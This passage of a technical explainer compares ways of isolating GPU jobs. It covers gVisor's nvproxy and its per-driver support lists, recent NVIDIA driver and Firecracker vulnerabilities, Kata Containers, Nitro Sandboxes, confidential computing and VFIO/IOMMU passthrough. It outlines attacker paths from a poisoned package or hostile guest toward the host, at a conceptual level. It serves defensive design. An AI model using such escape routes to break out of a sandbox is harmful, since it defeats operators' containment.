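It was unclear at first how often this would happen. In *Support for KVM when using nvproxy*, Weld (2024) asked gVisor's developers about the KVM platform because it might be faster. Jamie Liu of Google replied that programs might always use an address that happened to be free, in which case a few small changes could be enough.

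nixprime (2025), in *Allow nvproxy to be enabled on platform/kvm*, found that CUDA programs always map 2 MB of unified memory at a fixed address, even if they never use the feature. In limited testing, this mapping worked after nixprime changed how the sentry made it. But programs that used unified memory sometimes failed, depending on where Linux had randomly placed the program and the sentry in memory.

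Random failures are probably unacceptable for a cloud that runs any program its customers send. An operator whose jobs never use unified memory might accept them, and nixprime believed that most programs avoid it for performance reasons. gVisor could also steer the job away from addresses that the sentry uses, but that would reveal the sentry's memory layout to the job, which would help an attacker.

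The KVM platform also has a problem with caching. Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, but they often have to treat GPU memory differently, or data may not reach the GPU when it should. With systrap, the host's kernel chooses the right setting for each mapping, but the KVM platform marks all of the job's memory for normal caching. Liu had expected the processor to correct this on both Intel and AMD machines, but nixprime found that KVM mostly corrects it on Intel and not on AMD.

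### Why each driver version needs its own definitions

To copy a parameter block, the sentry needs a definition of its exact layout. If a new driver version adds a field in the middle, every later field moves, and a sentry with the old definition would misread those fields. It might then check the wrong value or pass the driver a meaningless address.

NVIDIA does not promise to keep these layouts stable. Its own software doesn't need them to be, because NVIDIA requires the kernel driver and the libraries that programs use to be the same version. gVisor sits between the two, so it has to be updated when the layouts change.

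nvproxy therefore has a list of driver versions that it supports. If the host's version is not on the list, registering the GPU devices fails with an error, as the code in gVisor's *nvproxy.go* (2023) shows. This is inconvenient but safer than guessing. gVisor's *package nvproxy*, from July 2025, describes how the code looks up the permitted ioctls, inner commands and object classes separately for each version. The list began with two versions in June 2023. Operators can print the current one with the command "runsc nvproxy list-supported-drivers", where runsc is the program that starts gVisor containers.

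NVIDIA releases new driver versions often and maintains several series at once. In April 2026, it issued version 8.0 of its release notes for the 580 series, which covered driver 580.159.03 (NVIDIA, 2026). Version 10.0 covers 580.167.08. The May 2026 security updates applied to the 595, 580 and 535 Linux series, according to OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to research computing centres.

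A program can fail even with a supported driver if it uses a command that gVisor doesn't support yet. In 2024, PyTorch training across several GPUs failed on some hosts with A100s until gVisor added support for one missing ioctl. Other failures are harder to attribute. In the bug report *nvproxy: unknown control command 0x3d05*, a user with H100 hosts blamed a command that nvproxy did not recognise, but a developer who tried to reproduce the problem found that the program got stuck even without gVisor.

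### What still depends on NVIDIA's driver

nvproxy's developers never intended it to separate GPU jobs from each other. The design document lists as a non-goal any extra isolation between them "beyond that provided by the driver and hardware". If the two teams' jobs in the example ran under gVisor on the same host, NVIDIA's driver would still be responsible for keeping one job away from the other's GPU memory. Google Cloud tells customers not to let sandboxed jobs take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them.

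By default, the driver stops a program from using objects that another program created. The design document suggested that nvproxy could track every object and make the same check if the driver's protection seemed inadequate. Even with that check, the driver would still have to carry out each permitted command correctly.

If the driver has a bug in a command that nvproxy permits, a job may be able to trigger the bug from inside the sandbox with parameters that look valid. The attacker could then take over the host's kernel without first breaking into the sentry.

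nvproxy does not add any hardware protection either. Which parts of main memory the GPU can reach by DMA depends on NVIDIA's driver and on how the operator has configured the host, including the IOMMU.

The seccomp filter around the sentry is also weaker for GPU commands than for other calls. It can limit the sentry to the NVIDIA ioctls on its list, but it can't check the class of a new object or the number of an inner command, because these are in the parameter block and seccomp can't read memory.

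The sentry normally checks those details, but an attacker who takes over the sentry can bypass the checks and send any of the inner commands, including those nvproxy would have refused. Letting filters read the parameter block would not fully solve this, because another thread could change the block after the filter reads it and before the driver does.

gVisor handles TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in a similar way, through a component called tpuproxy. It permits only listed ioctls but passes them on with little intervention. *TPU Support* acknowledges that gVisor is much less effective against flaws in the TPU driver than against other kernel flaws, and that it does not check the memory areas used for DMA. Newer TPUs use VFIO, the Linux framework for giving programs or virtual machines direct control of a device, which could limit DMA through the IOMMU. gVisor does not set this up by default.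 Google's managed Kubernetes service, GKE, has supported TPU jobs in gVisor since version 1.31.3.

### Flaws in NVIDIA's driver

NVIDIA publishes security bulletins for its drivers every few months. In October 2025, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver* listed six flaws in the Linux driver. According to eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms*, the January 2026 bulletin covered use-after-free errors, in which code keeps using memory it has already released, and integer overflows, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it.

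TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that the May 2026 updates fixed 14 flaws, most of them high-severity. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, was a use-after-free error in the Linux driver with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, also listed a time-of-check to time-of-use error and a flaw that gave improper access to GPU resources, both scored 7.8.

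Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counted 15 flaws in May and rated all of them low. Exploiting them requires local access, meaning the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. NVIDIA's higher ratings are the better guide for a host that runs untrusted jobs, because every attacker there starts with local access, unlike on a private desktop.

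The September 2026 bulletin was far larger. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reported 98 flaws in the display driver, 63 high-severity and 35 medium. They included reads and writes outside the intended memory area, use-after-free errors, integer overflows, faulty access checks and type confusion, in which code treats one kind of data as another. Some were in the driver's kernel code and others in firmware. The total was 114, including the flaws in NVIDIA's software for sharing GPUs between virtual machines.

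The increase shows that the driver code behind nvproxy still contained many serious errors three years after nvproxy's release. The driver had not necessarily become worse, because NVIDIA may have looked harder for old mistakes. Not all 98 flaws matter for a gVisor host, since the bulletin covers both Windows and Linux.

It is unknown how many of these flaws nvproxy would block. nvproxy would stop an attack that needs a command or object class it does not permit, which probably covers some flaws in graphics functions that a CUDA job does not need. It would stop an attack that uses a permitted command with an invalid value only if its developers had written a check for that value. A flaw that depends on the timing of several valid commands would be even harder to block.

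Public descriptions rarely contain enough detail to tell these cases apart. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23278* (2025) describes a flaw in which an attacker could use "a call with crafted parameters" to make the driver use an invalid position in a list. A filter might catch that call, but the entry does not name the call or its parameters. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a race condition that could leak sensitive memory, also without naming the commands involved. In 2023, nvproxy's developers also concluded that NVIDIA had published too little information for them to work out how many driver flaws they could block.

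Operators should therefore treat nvproxy as a way to reduce exposure to driver flaws, and still install driver updates quickly. But nvproxy can delay those updates. If NVIDIA ships the fix for a serious flaw in a driver version that nvproxy does not yet support, the operator has to wait for a new gVisor release, run GPU jobs without gVisor, or keep using the vulnerable driver.

### Whether gVisor is practical for GPU jobs

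Engineers disagree about whether this maintenance makes gVisor unsuitable for GPU work. Landon Clipp, a software engineer who has worked for the AI cloud company Lambda, built a service for running customers' GPU containers and chose Kata Containers for it. According to the summary of Clipp's interview in KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), gVisor "doesn't work for GPU workloads" because Google has to update it for every driver release and it supports only a handful of GPUs.

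Google Cloud sells the combination that Clipp rejects. Its documentation for GKE Sandbox lists these NVIDIA GPUs for use with gVisor:

| GPU | Status | GKE version |
|---|---|---|
| T4, L4, A100 (40 GB and 80 GB), H100 (80 GB) | Generally available | From 1.29.15, 1.30.11, 1.31.7 or 1.32.2, depending on the release series |
| H200, B200, GB200 | Preview | 1.34.0 and later |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Preview, whole GPUs only | 1.34.1 and later |
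| V100, P100 | Not supported | None planned |

The nine supported models are a small part of NVIDIA's range, but they include the main ones used for large AI training runs since 2020. The newest are still in preview, so Clipp's complaint about support is partly valid for anyone buying current hardware. gVisor is unlikely to add support for the V100 and P100, because nvproxy relies on the open-source version of NVIDIA's driver, which works only on the Turing generation and later.

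Clipp and Google largely agree on the facts. Google also has to match gVisor to the driver, and for each GKE version it supports only the default driver and the latest one. It can do this because it develops gVisor and supplies the hosts' operating system. A smaller cloud company that wants to offer new GPUs as soon as they arrive depends on someone else's schedule.

An AI developer with its own cluster can choose a driver from gVisor's supported list and upgrade only when the list includes the next one. It also has to check that its jobs use only the supported functions. On GKE, gVisor supports only CUDA jobs, and they can't use RDMA or IMEX (NVIDIA's service for sharing GPU memory between machines). The example job, which runs on two hosts, might therefore have to use a slower network connection.

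There is little evidence about production use of gVisor with GPUs. gVisor's developers name Google's Cloud Run and DigitalOcean's App Platform as services that run customers' code in gVisor, but that is weak evidence of GPU use. ayushr2's comment that most users on GKE now have driver version 580 or later suggests that nvproxy has regular users there, and bug reports from people with A100 and H100 hosts also suggest regular use. None of these sources gives the number of GPU jobs that run under gVisor.

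Clipp's conclusion is too broad, since gVisor runs CUDA jobs on the GPUs that Google lists. It is also the only option for GPU jobs in GKE Sandbox, because the service's other sandbox, a microVM built with Kata Containers, does not support GPUs.

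## Kata Containers and Firecracker: a separate kernel for each job

Kata Containers and Firecracker run each job in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Most programs that work in an ordinary container also work there, because the virtual machine runs Linux itself, whereas gVisor's developers have to imitate it feature by feature. However, the host has to set aside memory for a second operating system, start it before the job can begin, and provide it with devices.

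### Kata, Firecracker and microVMs

Kata is a container runtime, while Firecracker is only a virtual machine monitor and doesn't handle containers. A microVM is a virtual machine that has few virtual devices, starts fast and uses little memory. People often use the three terms interchangeably.

Kata can use Firecracker as its monitor, but each also works without the other. AWS Lambda, Amazon's serverless service, normally runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs without Kata. Kata often uses QEMU, a much larger monitor, instead of Firecracker.

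Whether a Kata job can use a GPU depends on the virtual machine monitor. Mirantis' *Running AI Workloads in Hardware-Isolated Sandboxes with k0s and Kata Containers* recommends using Firecracker for faster starts and keeping GPU passthrough inside the Kata virtual machine. An operator can't do both for the same job because Firecracker does not offer GPU passthrough.

### How a virtual machine confines a kernel

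A kernel normally has complete control of the processor, so a host can't simply run a second one next to its own. Intel and AMD solved this in the mid-2000s by adding the processor mode in which guests run. In that mode, a guest's kernel can manage its own programs and memory as usual, but it can't turn the mode off.

Virtual machines protect the host's memory with a separate mechanism, a second layer of address translation. Every kernel keeps tables that translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. The processor translates each address in the guest a second time, using tables that only the host can change. This second set covers only memory the host has given the guest, so an attacker who controls the guest's kernel can write any address into the first set and still not reach the host's memory.

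KVM makes these processor features available to ordinary host programs. The monitor uses KVM to create a virtual machine, assigns part of its own memory to the guest, and creates one or more virtual processors. It then loads a kernel into the guest's memory and starts it through KVM. The guest runs until an exit, which is a switch back to the host. KVM handles many exits itself, for example when the guest first uses memory that the host has assigned but not yet supplied. It passes others to the monitor, mainly those that involve devices.

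When the training script in the example job reads a file from a virtual disk, its system call goes to the guest's kernel. If the data is not already in the guest's memory, the guest's disk driver writes a request into a queue that the monitor can also read, and notifies the host. The monitor fetches the data from the host's storage with an ordinary system call, copies it into the guest's memory, and signals the guest that the data is ready. Most virtual disks and network cards work this way, using a standard called virtio.

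### What an attacker still has to break

If a poisoned package in the example job takes over the guest's kernel, it can read everything in the virtual machine, including the service-account token and any weights in memory. It must exploit another flaw to reach the host or the other team's job.

The monitor is an obvious target because it processes requests that the guest controls. A hostile guest kernel can put impossible lengths and addresses into a queue, or change a request while the monitor is reading it. A bug in the monitor could then let the attacker run code there. Since the monitor is a process on the host, the attacker may need one more flaw, in the host's kernel, to control the whole machine. This is much easier if the monitor runs as root. Kata's documentation includes a guide to running the monitor without root privileges, which operators of untrusted code should follow.

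KVM runs inside the host's kernel, so a serious flaw in KVM can give the attacker control of the host even if the monitor has no flaw. Other parts of the host's kernel also handle data from the guest, such as network packets. Some processor flaws have let one guest read another's data without any flaw in the software.

A Kata job's system calls go to the guest's kernel rather than the host's. Exits, device requests and network traffic still reach the host, but these are a much smaller set of inputs than the several hundred system calls that Linux offers to an ordinary container. Mirantis exaggerates when it argues that this makes the host kernel's attack surface "effectively zero".

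### How Kata starts a job

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that always share a host. Kata normally creates one virtual machine for each pod. If the example job's specification names a Kata runtime, the job starts as follows:

1. The Kubernetes agent on the host reads the runtime's name in the specification and passes the pod to containerd.
2. containerd calls Kata's shim, a host program that starts the pod and stays in contact with it.
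3. Kata reads its configuration file, which sets the guest's memory, number of processors, kernel and basic file system.
4. Kata starts the monitor, which creates the virtual machine. According to Mirantis, the guest takes roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds to boot.
5. A program called the Kata agent starts inside the guest, sets up the container and starts the training script.

The shim sends instructions to the agent over vsock, a direct channel between host and guest that does not use the network. To bring the container's files into the guest, Kata often uses virtio-fs, which makes a host directory appear inside the virtual machine. The example job's checkpoint directory could be shared the same way. The host program that serves these files handles requests from the guest, so it is another possible target for an attacker.

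The guest's kernel comes from the operator's Kata installation, not from the job's image, so a researcher or AI agent can't choose a vulnerable kernel by choosing an old image. But the operator must keep both the host and guest kernels up to date. After a flaw like Copy Fail, updating only the host would leave every Kata guest vulnerable.

AWS's 2024 *Enhancing Kubernetes workload isolation and security using Kata Containers* lists Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker among the virtual machine monitors that Kata supports. Cloud Hypervisor has fewer devices than QEMU but can pass physical devices through to a guest. According to the release notes for Kata Containers *4.4.0*, guests using Cloud Hypervisor can have up to 512 virtual processors on Intel and AMD machines. This helps on large GPU hosts, where preparing data for the GPUs can occupy many processor cores.

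Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes a QEMU-based set-up for NVIDIA GPUs. The operator installs NVIDIA's GPU Operator, software that manages the GPUs on each Kubernetes host. A job's specification then names the runtime kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu and requests GPUs in the same section that sets memory limits. QEMU gives the guest direct control of the GPU, so NVIDIA's kernel driver runs in the guest instead of on the host.

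### Firecracker's short list of devices

Firecracker's designers tried to give an attacker as little as possible to work with. QEMU can imitate many kinds of hardware, including floppy disk drives. Firecracker's website lists only five emulated devices. Northflank's *GPU sandboxes* counts six:

- a network card
- a disk
- a vsock channel to the host
- a serial console for text output
- a minimal keyboard controller
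- a "balloon", which lets the host take back memory that the guest isn't using.

Both device counts are out of date, since Firecracker's 2026 release notes also mention a random number generator and a type of persistent memory. The list of devices is still short, and an operator does not have to give every device to every guest.

The small design also saves time and memory. According to Firecracker, a microVM boots in under 125 milliseconds, one host can create up to 150 per second, and each adds less than 5 MiB of overhead on top of the memory its guest uses. These savings matter a great deal to Lambda, which handles more than 15 trillion calls a month. A training job that runs for days benefits less, but an AI agent that starts a fresh sandbox for each short test would benefit.

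A program called the jailer sets up a second barrier around Firecracker's monitor. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) explains that the jailer starts with root privileges, puts the future monitor into its own directory, namespaces and cgroups, and sets resource limits. It then drops its privileges and replaces itself with Firecracker, so no privileged helper keeps running next to the virtual machine. Firecracker also applies seccomp filters to itself.

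These are mostly the features that make up an ordinary container, but they can be much stricter here because they restrict a single program with known requirements, as the filter on gVisor's sentry does. An attacker who broke out of the guest into the monitor would have no root privileges and could see very few of the host's files.

### Why Firecracker left out GPUs

GPUs connect to a computer through PCI, a standard that lets an operating system find and configure devices. For years, Firecracker's guests had no PCI. At boot, the monitor passed the guest's kernel the location of each virtual device, a simpler method that needed less code. A guest therefore had nowhere to attach a GPU, and NVIDIA's driver would not have found one.

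Northflank describes Firecracker's lack of GPU passthrough as a deliberate choice to keep the attack surface small. Without passthrough, services built on Firecracker, such as E2B, Fly.io Sprites and Vercel Sandbox, can't sandbox GPU jobs.

GPU passthrough also conflicts with some of the features that make Firecracker efficient. Normally, the host can wait to allocate memory until a guest uses it, so more guests fit on one machine. But a GPU may read or write the guest's memory by DMA at any time, so the host usually has to allocate all of it in advance and keep it in place. Firecracker can also save a running guest to disk as a snapshot and restore it later. With a physical GPU attached, a useful snapshot would have to include the GPU's state, which the monitor can't simply copy.

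Firecracker added optional PCI support for virtual devices in version 1.13.0, released in 2025. The release notes for version 1.16.0, released in June 2026, describe a preview feature for adding PCI disks, persistent memory and network cards to a running guest, or removing them. These are also virtual devices that the monitor emulates.

PCI support removes one obstacle to using a GPU, but the monitor also has to work with VFIO to give the guest control of the physical card.

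Some other sandboxes based on virtual machines already support GPU passthrough. Docker Sandboxes, which run AI agents and other code in virtual machines, offer it as an experimental option. According to Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, the option works only on Linux hosts with Intel or AMD processors, and only with GPUs that nothing else is using.

### Flaws in virtual machine monitors

A flaw soon found in Firecracker's new PCI code justified its developers' caution. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-5747*, the flaw arrived with PCI support in version 1.13.0 and let someone with root access in a guest make Firecracker write outside the intended memory area. This could crash the monitor or possibly run code on the host, though running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or certain snapshot settings. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed the flaw.

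The flaw depended on changing a device's queue settings after the device had started. According to Firecracker's release notes for version 1.14.4, the PCI code now rejects such changes, as the older non-PCI code already did. The same release fixed a problem in the virtual random number generator that let a guest make Firecracker use excessive memory on the host.

The jailer had its own flaw on Arm machines. While still running as root, it wrote a file inside the monitor's directory and then changed the file's owner, without checking that the path led to the expected file. antiTree compares this to common mistakes in other privileged set-up programs. It also resembles the 2025 runc flaws, in which runc followed links that an attacker had planted.

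In 2026, Cloud Hypervisor fixed a use-after-free error in its virtual disk (CVE-2026-45782). Both Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker are written in Rust, which is designed to prevent such memory errors. Rust helps, but a monitor has to share memory with a guest that may change it at any moment, and the compiler can't check all of that code.

An attacker may be able to escape the guest without a flaw in the monitor. In November 2026, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* reported a demonstration in which code inside a Firecracker guest gained root on the host. The demonstration used PwnEscape, the flaw in the Linux kernel's TCP code that had exposed host memory at Vercel. Firecracker's short device list does not remove such flaws from the host's kernel.

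Despite these cases, microVMs still protect the host better than ordinary containers do. An attacker who starts as an ordinary user in the guest would have to become root there before using CVE-2026-5747, and even then might only crash the monitor. With an ordinary container, Copy Fail alone could make any user root on the host. But many jobs already run as root in their guest, so operators should not count on that first step for much protection. They also need to update the host's kernel and the monitor as promptly as they would update the kernel on a host that runs ordinary containers.

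### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

Running Kata on a rented cloud machine is often difficult. The machine is usually a virtual machine itself, and Northflank notes that most cloud providers do not make KVM available inside it. Customers then have to rent a whole physical server or find a machine type that allows one virtual machine to run inside another.

*AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) reports that AWS introduced a different solution, Nitro Sandboxes, on 9 November 2026. The service gives individual pods their own virtual machines on the customer's existing cloud instance. It also works with ECS, AWS's container scheduler.

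Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*, explains that these sandbox virtual machines run next to the customer's instance, not inside it. The instance supplies processor time and memory, but each sandbox is a separate guest of Nitro, AWS's virtualization system. If code escapes from a sandbox's container and takes over the sandbox's kernel, it still has to get through the same type of boundary that separates AWS customers from each other.

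Nitro also handles devices differently from a typical KVM host. Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, told Techstrong TV that virtual networking and storage run on separate computers in the same enclosure. The main processors run only the small amount of software that divides up processor time and memory. A flaw in a Nitro virtual disk would therefore not automatically give an attacker control of the processors that run customers' jobs.

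A job selects the service by setting its Kubernetes RuntimeClass to `isolated-sandbox` or `confidential-sandbox`. The `isolated-sandbox` mode protects the host and other jobs from the sandbox, and `confidential-sandbox` also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators. AWS charges nothing extra for either mode, though customers still pay for the instance.

InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes each sandbox as a Firecracker microVM and lists some restrictions from AWS's documentation. Sandboxes can't use GPU passthrough, and customers can run at most five per virtual processor. On instances where each processor core runs two threads at once, only half the computing power is available.

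The example training job therefore can't run in a Nitro Sandbox. An AI developer could still use one for supporting work, such as installing packages, preparing data, or letting an agent test a script on a small sample without a GPU. That would keep much of the untrusted code off the GPU hosts, but the finished script and its packages would still have to run on a GPU host.

### GPU functions on AWS Lambda

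Lambda began to offer GPUs in November 2026, but AWS had not found a way to attach them to Firecracker. InfoQ's *AWS Lambda Now Runs GPU Inference with 48 Concurrent Invocations* (2026) reports that the new functions use Lambda Managed Instances, a version of the service that runs on cloud machines reserved for one customer. Up to 48 calls at a time can share one model on each GPU.

AWS's *Lambda Managed Instances* lists Firecracker microVMs as the isolation for ordinary Lambda and containers as the isolation for Managed Instances. With ordinary Lambda, each execution environment (where a customer's function runs) handles one call at a time. According to AWS, an environment in Managed Instances can handle several calls at once. In Python, each of these calls gets its own process, but the processes share a container.

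Calls to a shared GPU model are probably even less isolated, because a single program usually loads the model and processes every user's requests. A user who exploited a flaw in that program might be able to read other users' requests or steal the model.

AWS's *Best practices for Lambda Managed Instances* advises customers not to rely on containers to separate untrusted workloads. It recommends putting workloads that are not mutually trusted in separate capacity providers, which are a customer's pools of cloud machines. This puts a virtual machine boundary between the workloads. Functions from different teams in the same pool are separated only by containers.

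This arrangement is reasonable for a company that serves its own model with code it trusts, but it is a poor choice for running experiment code from several teams in one pool. The Lambda name could easily mislead people about the boundary.

### Protecting a job from its host

Confidential computing protects a guest from its host, including the host's kernel, virtual machine monitor and administrators, whereas sandboxing protects the host from code in the guest. An AI developer might want confidential computing when it loads valuable weights onto another company's machines.

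The main technologies are SEV-SNP on AMD processors and TDX on Intel processors. Both encrypt the guest's memory with keys the host can't read and prevent the host from secretly changing that memory. The host can still switch the guest off or refuse to run it.

Attestation is how a confidential guest proves that it is genuine before it receives secrets. When the monitor starts the guest, the processor calculates a measurement, a short code that changes if the measured software changes. Cloud Hypervisor's support for SEV-SNP includes the guest's kernel, start-up settings and initial file system in this measurement. The guest then obtains a report that contains the measurement and the processor's signature, and sends it to a key server. If the signature is valid and the measurement matches the expected one, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

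Attestation proves which software the guest started with, but that software may still have flaws. If the example job installs a poisoned package after receiving the key, the package can read the decrypted weights from inside the guest. The original measurement would not reveal the package, because it was installed later.

Confidential computing can even make such a job harder to catch. A host can normally inspect a guest's memory after suspicious behaviour, but a confidential guest hides its memory from the host's security tools as well as from dishonest administrators. Operators can watch the guest's network traffic from outside but need monitoring software inside it to see much more.

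Kata offers confidential versions of its GPU runtime for AMD and Intel processors. The GPU needs separate protection because the processor's encryption does not cover the GPU's memory. NVIDIA first supported this protection in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The driver in the guest sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU, and the GPU provides a signed report that lets the guest verify the GPU before sending any data.

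In early 2026, the early-access documentation in NVIDIA's *Platform Support* allowed each confidential container only one GPU, in passthrough mode. It covered Hopper GPUs on AMD hosts with SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA had not evaluated other combinations. Under the one-GPU limit, the team in the example would have had to split its four-GPU job across four containers.

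## Giving a virtual machine a whole GPU

GPU passthrough assigns a physical GPU to one virtual machine, whose kernel controls it directly. The host needs no NVIDIA driver for that GPU, and nothing on the host checks or forwards the job's GPU commands, unlike in gVisor, where nvproxy does this.

On Linux, passthrough relies on VFIO, a part of the kernel that lets an ordinary program control a device while the IOMMU limits which memory the device can reach. In passthrough, that program is the virtual machine monitor, usually QEMU. VFIO works with many kinds of devices and processors, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page.

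### From the host's driver to the guest's

To give the example job a GPU inside a virtual machine, the operator and the monitor go through these steps:

1. The operator stops every host program that is using the GPU and detaches the GPU from NVIDIA's driver.
2. The operator binds the GPU to vfio-pci, VFIO's driver for PCI devices. This driver runs no work on the GPU. It keeps other drivers away and creates a device file through which a monitor can take control.
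3. QEMU opens the device file and tells VFIO which memory the guest will use. The host's kernel pins that memory and enters it in the IOMMU's tables.
4. QEMU maps the GPU's device address windows into the guest.
5. The guest boots, finds the GPU on its virtual PCI bus and loads NVIDIA's driver.

The first two steps need only a few commands. In a guide from Kata Containers, the user looks up the GPU's PCI address, writes "vfio-pci" into one of the device's settings files, detaches the current driver and makes Linux choose a driver again. The number in the new device file's name, such as /dev/vfio/192, is the GPU's IOMMU group number.

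A device address window is a range of addresses that leads to a device instead of main memory. Engineers call it a BAR, after the base address register that stores its location. When the processor writes to an address in one of the GPU's windows, the data goes to the GPU's control registers or its memory. The host adds the windows to the second set of address tables that every virtual machine has, so the guest's driver can access the GPU through them with ordinary instructions, usually without an exit to the host.

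When the GPU finishes a task, it notifies the guest with an interrupt. Devices send interrupts by writing to special addresses, so a hostile guest might try to make the GPU send false ones to the host. Modern IOMMUs can check interrupts as well as memory requests.

### How the IOMMU confines the GPU

When the GPU fetches a batch of training examples by DMA, its request contains a memory address and an identifier for the GPU. The IOMMU uses the identifier to find the GPU's tables, then translates the address. With passthrough, the tables map the guest's own addresses to the guest's memory.

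Suppose a guest has 8 GB of memory, which the host has supplied in two pieces. Guest addresses from 0 to 4 GB are at 40 to 44 GB in the host's memory, and those from 4 to 8 GB are at 96 to 100 GB. The other team's job is using the host's memory from 44 to 60 GB. (Real tables divide memory into much smaller pieces, often of 4 KB.)

| Address the GPU requests | Entry in the IOMMU's tables | Result |
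|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 0–4 GB leads to 40–44 GB | The GPU reaches 41 GB, which belongs to the guest |
| 6 GB | 4–8 GB leads to 96–100 GB | The GPU reaches 98 GB, which belongs to the guest |
| 41 GB | None | The IOMMU blocks the request |
| 50 GB | None | The IOMMU blocks the request |

The request for address 41 GB fails even though the guest owns the memory there, because the guest's addresses stop at 8 GB. A hostile driver can put any address into a request, but none leads to the other team's memory, and only the host's kernel can change the tables.

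The IOMMU does not protect the guest from its own GPU, because the IOMMU's tables map all of the guest's memory. It also has to be switched on in both the machine's firmware settings and Linux. Some software checks this, such as the GPU plugin described in Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*, which will not start in passthrough mode if the IOMMU is off.

Many set-up guides also recommend the Linux option "iommu=pt", which lets devices that the host uses skip address translation for speed. The IOMMU would therefore do little to contain an attacker who took over a network card that the host controls. A GPU bound to VFIO still gets its own translation tables.

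### Why an IOMMU group cannot be split

The IOMMU can confine a device only if it receives that device's requests and can tell them apart from other devices' requests. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* defines an IOMMU group as the smallest set of devices that the IOMMU can isolate from everything else. A group often contains a single device, but it can contain several.

Older PCI devices usually share a group because they connect through a bridge that puts its own identifier on all their requests. The IOMMU can't distinguish one device's requests from another's, so it can't give each device its own tables. Debian's copy of the kernel documentation gives two other reasons for grouping devices. A card with several functions may have hidden connections between them, and some bridges can pass a request from one device to another without sending it through the IOMMU.

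Suppose a GPU and a network card shared an IOMMU group, and the operator gave the GPU to a guest but left the network card with the host. The guest could use the GPU to write to the card's control registers and make the card read or overwrite the host's memory. The IOMMU would allow this because the final request would come from the host's own card. VFIO therefore treats the group as the unit of ownership, so a guest can't use one device in a group while a host driver is using another, and two guests can't split a group.

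A PCI feature called Access Control Services (ACS) can force bridges to send requests through the IOMMU, which makes smaller IOMMU groups possible. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* tells operators to enable it. An unofficial kernel patch makes Linux report separate groups on hardware without ACS, but it does not stop the devices from reaching each other, so operators should not use it on hosts that run untrusted code.

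Consumer graphics cards include an audio device that sends sound over the monitor cable, and the operator has to detach it together with the GPU. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 don't have one.

### What passthrough changes for an attacker

With passthrough, a flaw in NVIDIA's kernel driver endangers the guest's kernel instead of the host's, but an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel gets direct control of the GPU, a complex device that runs its own firmware.

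Under Kata, the example job's training script runs in a container inside the guest, so it would not start with control of the guest's kernel. The script sends ioctls to the guest's driver, and nothing filters them as nvproxy would. A poisoned package could therefore try any of the driver flaws that NVIDIA discloses every few months. If one worked, the attacker would control the guest's kernel.

An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can write to the GPU's registers and send commands to its firmware that NVIDIA's driver would never send. Even if they take over the firmware, the IOMMU still checks every memory request the GPU makes. To reach the host, they need a flaw in the IOMMU or its setup, in the connections between PCI devices, or in the code that presents the GPU to the guest. Firmware changes that outlast the job could also harm the GPU's next user, as the next section explains.

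The table compares what a hostile job can reach with an ordinary container, with gVisor and with Kata using passthrough.

| Target | Ordinary container | gVisor with nvproxy | Kata with passthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel's system calls | Directly, except those that seccomp blocks | Only by taking over the sentry | Only by taking over the guest's kernel and then the monitor |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | The host's driver, with any ioctl | The host's driver, with the ioctls that nvproxy permits | The guest's driver, with any ioctl |
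| Result of a serious driver flaw | Control of the host's kernel | Control of the host's kernel, if nvproxy permits the commands | Control of the guest's kernel |
| GPU registers and firmware | Mostly through the host's driver | Mostly through the host's driver | Directly, after taking over the guest's kernel |
| Main memory, by DMA | Whatever the host's driver makes available to the GPU | Whatever the host's driver makes available to the GPU | The guest's memory |
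| Other code on the host | runc and NVIDIA's toolkit | The sentry, the gofer and NVIDIA's toolkit | QEMU, KVM and VFIO |

This exchange is good for a host that runs untrusted code. VFIO is far smaller and simpler than NVIDIA's driver, and an attacker who compromises the firmware still needs at least one more flaw to threaten the host's memory. However, the firmware is closed, so operators can't easily check it for flaws or tampering.

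Passthrough also makes driver updates easier than nvproxy does. The operator can put a new driver in the guest's image without waiting for a gVisor release that supports it, and jobs get the new driver the next time they start. The driver still has to match the guest's kernel, so updating either one usually means rebuilding the image.

### Kata's reference path

NVIDIA and Kata maintain a reference setup for passthrough, and Kata's developers test it automatically. NVIDIA's GPU Operator binds the GPUs on each host to vfio-pci and reports them to Kubernetes. When a job requests a GPU, the Kubernetes agent on the host reserves a specific one.

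Kata then has to identify the GPU that the agent reserved. Kubernetes normally names the device in its request to create the container, but Kata attaches the GPU earlier, when it starts the virtual machine. According to the Kata Containers documentation, Kata therefore queries the agent directly. It then looks up the GPU's device file and PCI address and starts QEMU with the GPU attached. In Kubernetes versions before 1.34, an administrator has to enable the function that handles this query.

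Cold-plugging attaches a device before the guest boots. Hot-plugging adds it to a running guest, whose kernel must then fit a GPU's very large address windows around addresses it has already assigned. Kata's reference set-up supports only cold-plugging for NVIDIA GPUs.

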